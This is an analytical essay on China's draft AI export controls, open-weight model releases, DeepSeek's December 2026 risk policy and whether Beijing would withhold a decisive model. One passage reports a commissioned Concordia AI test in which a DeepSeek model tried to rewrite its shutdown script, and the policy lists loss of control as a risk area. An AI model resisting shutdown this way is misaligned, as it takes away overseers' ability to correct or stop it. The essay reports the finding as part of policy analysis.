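
The closest precedent is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US government issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May. It set the licensing threshold for closed models at 10²⁶ training operations. The Chinese ministries have proposed the same threshold but added the limits on size and ranking.

The American rule exempted published weights, so a developer could have posted a model of any strength without applying for a licence or telling the US Commerce Department. The department would have needed a new rule to stop such a release. The Chinese ministries would exempt only weights that are already public, so a developer would have to apply for each new release above the limits.

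Both sets of rules would still have given companies a similar incentive to publish the weights of their top models, because doing so would have let foreign customers run them on their own servers without the company going through the harder licensing process. The exemption would have mattered more in practice for China, whose companies regularly publish models near the top of their range. The leading American developers were keeping their top models closed, so the American exemption would have covered few of the models that Washington cared about most.

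Yuyuan Tantian argues that the United States decides who may have advanced AI by country and alliance, whereas China regulates particular acts of export by measurable standards. This is partly true, because the American framework gave easier terms to 18 close allies and the Chinese limits apply to every destination. But the favours China has promised members of the World AI Cooperation Organization also depend on the recipient's country. This preference is less explicit than the American one, and officials have not said how large the advantage would be.

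For ordinary foreign users, the draft is less restrictive than Washington's June 2026 order to Anthropic. That order treated online access as an export, but the Chinese spokesperson explicitly said the draft rules would not cover such access. Washington lifted most of its restrictions within weeks.

### A privilege for open source, or a permit

The draft arguably privileges open release, because it treats open release better than private transfer when officials could easily have done the opposite. Officials also expressed support for an open-source ecosystem in their explanation of the controls. The state media account Yuyuan Tantian observes that the spokesperson spent more time on what the rules don't cover than on what they do. It also argues that open weights make models safer to govern, because many researchers who can't afford to train a model can test a published one. State media would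 be unlikely to defend new controls with that argument if the leadership had already decided to end open releases.

The case for calling it a permit rests on the law. Until now, officials who wanted to stop a release have had to rely mostly on informal pressure. Under the draft, publishing the weights of a restricted model is an export, and the ministry offers the automatic licence as a convenience. The ministry could withdraw that licence from one category of models and keep it for the rest, or move an item from the restricted list to the prohibited one. The spokesperson promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops and gave the removal of outdated items as an example, but the same power allows officials to add new ones. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne described the proposal as one of China's efforts to limit transfers of tools that it considers vital to national security and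 to its competition with Washington.

Trade politics complicates both interpretations. The ministries published the draft soon after Xi visited the United States and the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted by China Money Network, saw the draft as a sign of how fragile the truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate. 荣智慧 thinks the list also gives China leverage in negotiations over AI rules. A government can benefit from threatening to restrict exports even if it would rather not do so, so some of the items may be weak evidence of what officials want in the long run.

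The privilege is probably real for the models of 2026. Officials had companies register instead of suspending releases, DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared registration within a week, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out while the comment period was still open. The permit would matter more for a model that frightened officials, because they would have a reason to refuse it and would already have the legal category and filing system to do so. Conditional openness would look like this in law, but a state that meant to remain open might also want the power to stop an exceptionally dangerous release, as Washington did with Anthropic's models. The draft therefore does little to distinguish between the exclusive-control view and its rivals.

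Licensing could also make the evidence harder to interpret. A public ban would be obvious, but a company that failed to get a licence might keep its model closed and cite costs or strategy, or give no reason. Alibaba gave no explanation when it launched Qwen4-Max without open weights the day after comments closed. It had good commercial reasons for withholding them, and the licensing rules were not yet in force. Once the rules are in force, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company that launches a closed model chose not to publish the weights or could not get permission.

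## Would releases continue if Chinese models became decisive?

Chinese companies have so far published their models while American companies had stronger ones, so even a state that wanted advanced AI only for itself could have allowed every release. A Chinese model that gave its owner a decisive advantage would be a much better test of the state's intentions, but as far as outsiders know, no company has built one. Until one does, the evidence is indirect and consists of the incentives the party-state would face, the rules DeepSeek wrote in December 2026 for its own strongest models, and the choices Beijing and Meta have made in comparable cases.

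### What makes a model decisive

A model is decisive if it gives its owner a military, cyber or research advantage that the owner can turn into a lasting gain before rivals match it. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in a rival's power grid and military networks, and its owner needs six months to exploit them. The lead is decisive if the rival needs a year to build an equal model, but not if it needs only three months, because it could then find and repair the flaws in time.

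By this standard, a model can top every public ranking, or be dangerous, without being decisive. Criminals might use it against small companies, for example, while governments have something better. A model might also be decisive against only some countries. In early July 2026, only some American organisations had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so a Chinese model that trailed Mythos could still have given Beijing an advantage over America's allies in Asia.

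A research advantage may matter most, because a model that speeds up work on its successor can put its developer further ahead with each generation. But the developer needs chips to run many copies of the model at once, and the United States has several times China's computing power. If a Chinese company published such a model, American laboratories could run more copies than the company could, and might gain more from it. China's shortage of chips, which is now one of its best reasons to publish models, would be a reason to keep this model's weights secret.

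### The argument for reversal

The case for expecting China to stop publishing rests on five premises:

1. A Chinese company builds a decisive model before its rivals do.
2. Officials recognise what the model can do before the company publishes it.
3. Withholding the weights would preserve the advantage for long enough to matter.
4. The leadership values the advantage more than the income and goodwill that publication brings.
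5. Officials can stop the company, and any other Chinese developer with a similar model.

If a Chinese company built a decisive model, officials would probably hear about it in time, because companies have had to register exports of listed technology since October 2026. But the officials might not understand what the model could do. Webster points out that Anthropic's alarming discoveries with Mythos, including old flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, took skilled security experts and a lot of computing power as well as a new model.

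Withholding the weights might not preserve the advantage. Rivals might be only a few months from the same result, or a spy might steal the weights. Foreign customers might also copy much of the model's ability by training their own models on its answers.

The premise about the leadership's priorities is easier to accept. The party-state treats AI as a strategic technology, and few governments would give their rivals a weapon those rivals could not build themselves.

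*Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release powerful open-weight models. If one of them had a decisive model, another might soon follow, so officials would have to restrain all of them to prevent a release, which they have the legal and informal means to do.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first premise holds and the other four have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, each given the ones before it. The chance that all of them hold is

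0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48.

Each of the four premises looks likely, but the conclusion depends on all of them, so its odds are about even. The chance that the weights stay private might be higher, because a leading company could close its model for its own reasons, as Moonshot's founder once said any leader would.

### What could keep the weights public

Chinese companies would lose users and goodwill if they ended open releases. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that the stakes could be enormous for China's AI industry, and worse for the foreign startups and research institutions that rely on its models. Some of those users would switch to other developers' models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* mentions six national AI projects built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including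 Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones.

But Beijing could avoid most of this loss by withholding the weights of only the strongest model. Foreign customers could still pay to use it through an API, and people who download small models would notice no change. The remaining loss looks small next to a lasting lead over the American armed forces.

Some American politicians think China plans to close its models eventually to make money. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on China, and found that "the monetization phase has begun". The chairmen compared the strategy with the spread of cheap telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which became so embedded in American networks that removing it cost billions. The comparison is weak for open weights, because anyone who has downloaded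 a model can run it indefinitely and move it to another host. The claim of a deliberate strategy also goes further than the evidence on DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose own interests explain most of their choices.

Companies might resist a ban, as they reportedly resisted tighter controls in the July 2026 talks. But a company with a decisive model would resist least, because it could charge a great deal for access and would gain little from giving the model away. The companies just behind it would have more reason to publish, because they would need the attention, so officials would have to worry about them too.

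A better reply, which Cheung and Wang report from a Z.ai engineer, is that the United States already has stronger models. That is persuasive for the models of 2026 but not for a decisive one, because the United States, the only country with the hardware to exploit such a model, would then have nothing as good of its own. At most, the reply shows that China may never have a decisive model to release.

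Official promises do little to ensure that China would continue releasing strong models. Xi and the State Council have praised open source without saying how strong a published model should be, so China could keep every promise they have made by publishing only small models.

### DeepSeek's release rules of December 2026

DeepSeek's founder promised in 2024 that the company would not switch to closed models. Its policy summary of 3 December 2026, which it took down within a day, is therefore the most direct evidence of how a Chinese champion of open weights would treat a frontier model. 智东西 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules! Not every model can be open-sourced"), describes the 12-page document in detail. In the document, DeepSeek repeated its commitment to open weights but set conditions that some models might not meet.

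The company assesses each model in four areas of risk:

- Cyberattacks, meaning above all the ability to carry out large-scale attacks.
- Chemical and biological weapons, where the question is whether the model makes them easier to develop, obtain or use.
- Harmful manipulation of large groups of people or of powerful decision-makers.
- Loss of control, which 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) ("DeepSeek sets 'thresholds' for open source") explains as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

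In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Tendency matters because a model that can deceive people does not necessarily try to, as 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; its strongest models face stricter review before open-sourcing").

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open models, which anyone can download, and the leading closed models, which people can use only through a controlled service. In each area, a model is at level L1 if it trails the best open model, L2 if it matches or beats the best open model but trails the leading closed models, and L3 if it matches or beats the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that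 DeepSeek grades each area separately and does not use overall benchmark rankings.

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a cyberattack test and the best closed model scores 80. Suppose also that DeepSeek has a new model that trails the best open models in the other three areas, so only its cyber score could raise its level.

| New model's cyber score | Level | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
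|---|---|---|
| 50 | L1 | Complete the ordinary safety assessment, including tests without external safeguards |
| 70 | L2 | Also analyse how close the risk comes to the company's red lines, apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| 85 | L3 | Also get the committee's approval, and show a sufficient, internally recorded margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

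A score of 85 would put the model under the strictest conditions even if it was mediocre at everything else. By the same method, Kimi K3 would probably have been rated L2 for cyberattacks in July 2026, since it did better than GLM-5.2 on the British and American tests but worse than the leading American models.

A red line is a level of risk that the company must not cross. DeepSeek refers to a framework by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网, the framework sets five kinds of red line, defined by where people use the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders would therefore have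 trouble checking whether an L3 model had passed.

A model's level can also change without any change to the model. If another company published a model that scored 75, DeepSeek's model with a score of 70 would drop from L2 to L1. This makes some sense, because attackers who can already download a better model gain little from a worse one, and DeepSeek records how much each release would add to existing risk. But if Chinese companies kept overtaking each other by small steps, each could point to the others' releases to justify its own, and the best open model could become very dangerous without anyone making a large jump. DeepSeek tries to guard against this by also recording cumulative risk.

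The tests without external safeguards matter because the filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights. In November, Concordia AI published an assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 that DeepSeek had commissioned. According to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model in a Concordia AI test tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

DeepSeek needs the approval of its AI ethics committee to publish a model at L2 or L3. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also says the people who evaluate models must be independent of those who manage releases. The committee is less independent, because some members work on the products whose release it judges.

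If the committee finds the risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, replace the model with another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) ("DeepSeek discloses AI systemic risk policy and sets red lines for open-sourcing models"). DeepSeek approves hosted services and published weights separately, so it could also sell access to a model without publishing its weights.

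### Safety, state pressure or both

There are good reasons to take the safety motive seriously. DeepSeek had paid for an outside assessment that produced embarrassing results, and it tests for the specific ways published weights are riskier than a hosted service. It also grades four areas separately, which it would not need to do if it only wanted an excuse to close its best model. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent had also recently announced steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, so concern about open models was spreading among Chinese developers.

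The state probably influenced the form of DeepSeek's policy. Since December 2023, Chinese rules on science ethics have required organisations that do sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, the same minimum that DeepSeek uses. DeepSeek also published its policy less than three weeks after comments closed on the draft export controls, under which it would need an automatic licence to publish its strongest models. If DeepSeek expects to apply for licences, it has a reason to show that it can assess risk itself.

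But DeepSeek's approach only partly resembles the export controls. The ministries proposed limits on size, training operations and overall ranking, whereas DeepSeek looks at particular dangers and rejects overall rankings. Its four areas are closer to the systemic risks in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, so DeepSeek may have been thinking of European regulators and customers as much as of Beijing.

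DeepSeek gave no reason for removing the document. Officials might have objected to a company announcing its own limits before the ministries had settled theirs. DeepSeek might equally have wanted to correct a mistake, or to stop the rumour that it was abandoning open source. The document's quick removal is only a slight reason to doubt that Beijing ordered the company to publish the policy.

DeepSeek most plausibly had its own safety concerns and wrote them into a policy that regulators at home and abroad would recognise. No one has produced evidence of an instruction to close frontier models, but the policy would make one easier to hide. Officials could privately tell DeepSeek that its safety margin was too small, and the company could then present the closure as an ordinary safety decision. DeepSeek could also use the policy to protect its API income, by judging a model too risky to release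 openly but safe enough to sell through its API. 刘 doubts that companies will keep their safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

### TikTok, Manus and Meta

Beijing has used the export catalogue before to keep a Chinese technology from American buyers. In August 2020 President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later, China's commerce and science ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008 and added technology that uses data analysis to recommend content to individual users. They did not mention TikTok, but ByteDance now needed a licence to transfer its algorithm to a buyer, and the company said it would comply.

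The change gave Beijing a say in the sale without forbidding it. Beijing kept that leverage through years of negotiations, and the deal that created an American joint venture in January 2026 let ByteDance license the algorithm instead of selling it. This precedent shows that officials can act within weeks when a valuable technology is about to leave the country, and that they may prefer negotiating terms to banning the transfer.

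Officials went further with Manus and prohibited Meta from buying it, even though the company had already moved to Singapore. Beijing was willing to upset foreign investors and Chinese founders to keep a capable team out of American ownership, although nobody had suggested that Manus was decisive.

Both cases make it more believable that Beijing would intervene over something more important, but neither involved publication. TikTok's algorithm was secret, and Meta wanted Manus for itself. An official who objects to an American company owning a technology may not object to everyone having it, and the draft export controls make the same distinction. Beijing could also put pressure on Manus through its founders, contracts and investors, but it has no similar way to control a file that thousands of foreigners have already copied.

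Meta's change of policy is a more direct precedent for closing an open model. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source the path forward for AI. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a judgement that a more recent Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", and warns that national AI projects may have to look elsewhere if Meta becomes more closed. Meta still released new open models in 2026.

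Meta also had commercial reasons, and no authoritarian government made the decision for it. Its example therefore makes any future Chinese closure weaker evidence that the state seeks exclusive control. In the earlier example of a China that led, a state seeking exclusive control would keep its best model closed with probability 0.9, and another state would do so with probability 0.4. A closure would then raise an observer's belief that China seeks exclusive control from 50% to about 69%. If the observer concludes from Meta's example that companies and ordinary governments would close a decisive model with probability 0.7, the same closure raises that belief only to about 56%.

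### Which dangers might change Beijing's mind

Webster considers several events that could make officials restrict open weights, starting with dissent at home. Webster thinks dissent is unlikely to prompt restrictions, although many people expect the Party to act once dissidents can use a strong model to evade its controls. Webster's reason is that the state checks the identity of internet users and watches the platforms people would need to reach a large audience. Published models also have some political limits trained into them, and the most capable ones need expensive hardware.

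The point about hardware will weaken as small models improve, and Alibaba already says that users can run a compressed Qwen model on a laptop. The point about platforms is stronger. A dissident with an excellent private model can write better messages and software but still has to send them through a network the state monitors. A ban on new Chinese releases would also leave dissidents with foreign models and the Chinese ones already public. Dissent is therefore unlikely to trigger such a ban, at least while the Party controls the internet.

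A serious cyberattack on China is a more likely reason for it to restrict releases. Webster leaves open whether any attackers have the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lack only a better model. He also thinks China would suffer if the world blamed a Chinese model for a disaster elsewhere, and compares the possible recriminations with those over Covid.

Officials' decisions in 2026 suggest that they will tolerate considerable cyber risk. They let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 after British and American testers had reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and they let the company publish the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Mark Witzke's warning, reported by Shen (2026), that China may find open models too dangerous once they approach Mythos could still prove right, because K3 was weaker than the leading American models. An actual attack would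 change the politics more than a test score would, though investigators might struggle to prove which model was involved, especially if the attackers had modified it.

Officials might also act if someone used a model to help make a new pathogen or a chemical weapon. Webster thinks that even a laboratory demonstration could alarm the leadership. The leadership could respond without a ban, since developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Removing the material protects better when weights are published, because users can strip out refusals. DeepSeek seems to have had this problem in mind when it wrote that developers of L2 models should prefer safeguards that still work after release.

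Finally, Webster sees an advantage in following behind, because Beijing would get a warning if something went badly wrong with an American model. How much warning depends on the lag. If people discover a danger three months after the American model appears, Chinese officials have three months left to act if their companies are six months behind, but only one month if the lag is four months. If China takes the lead, it gets no warning from American models.

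All these triggers concern danger to China rather than an opportunity to gain power over other countries, which is what the exclusive-control view is about. A decisive cyber model would present both the danger and the opportunity, since a tool that can break into American networks can also break into Chinese ones. If officials then ordered a company to keep its weights private, they could truthfully say they were preventing misuse, whatever else they planned to do with the model.

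### How far behind Chinese models are

The Silicon Valley estimate of a six-month lag, which Webster cited in August 2026, agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's finding of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* gives an older figure of about 15% for the performance gap between the best open and closed models, regardless of country. Shen noted in July that GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks. But Cheung and Wang report that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January that the gap with America in both performance and computing power might not have narrowed at all.

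The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If the best models double in ability every six months, a company six months behind has a model half as good. If they double every three months, its model is a quarter as good. Chinese companies could therefore fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months stayed the same.

The lag could also shrink if American companies slow down. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. If every leading American developer delayed by two months while Chinese developers kept working, a six-month lag would shrink to four months. One such delay could not give China a decisive lead, but it would give the American and Chinese governments more reason to worry about what Chinese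 companies released next.

American and Chinese officials disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and that American companies help supply the training data. China's Ministry of Commerce has said there is no evidence for the accusation against Moonshot. The committee wants to penalise distillation and the ministry was trying to avert sanctions, so neither statement settles how much distillation contributed.

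The answer affects how likely a decisive Chinese model is. A company that mostly copies its rivals' answers can catch up quickly, but it depends on their progress and would fall behind again if they blocked its access. If the committee is right, Chinese companies would find it much harder to overtake their rivals than to follow them. However, a developer that relies on distillation could still surpass the models it copies by combining answers from several of them, then improving its own model by trial and error on tasks with checkable solutions. DeepSeek trained its experimental R1-Zero without sample answers, so Chinese companies also have methods of their own.

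If China took the lead, distillation would work in the other direction. American companies could train on the best Chinese model's answers with just an account, without needing its weights. A state that wanted to protect a decisive advantage would therefore have to restrict API access as well as the publication of weights. The draft export controls don't require a license for foreign use of restricted models through APIs. Requiring one would be a clearer sign that the state wants exclusive control than banning the publication of weights, though fear of misuse could also explain it.

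### What a reversal could still withhold

Beijing cannot take back models that companies have already released. Foreign companies could keep running Kimi K3.1 Pro for years, adapt it to new tasks and train other models on its answers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For China, the main chokepoint is the developer, before it uploads the files.

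If Beijing banned further open releases, people who had already downloaded a Moonshot model would keep their copies but lose access to its successors. Those copies would gradually fall behind, and Moonshot would no longer fix their faults or add newer information. The effect on users would depend on what else was available. If American or European companies published something nearly as good, users would switch and lose very little. If Chinese models were far ahead of other open models, a ban would hurt small companies and poorer countries most, because they could not build replacements themselves. The US government and leading American laboratories would lose least, as long as they had better closed models of their own.

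The state could also use models that companies never announce. A developer may have a stronger model in testing than the one it sells, and officials could ask for access to it while public releases continued. Outsiders who judged China's intentions by Hugging Face releases would see no change. To keep such a model secret, the company would have to protect it against theft and its staff would have to stay loyal. DeepSeek promised in its policy to guard against unauthorised access to its weights, and the reported travel restrictions on AI researchers would serve the same purpose.

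A state that planned to withhold a decisive model could not safely wait until everyone agreed that it was decisive, because foreign governments would have copies within hours of its release. Officials would have to set the limit below that point and block some models that turned out to be harmless, as would a state that feared misuse. The first Chinese model that officials withhold will therefore probably not be decisive, and how they draw the limit will matter more than the model. They might restrict only dangerous abilities, as DeepSeek proposed for itself, or every model that leads the world.
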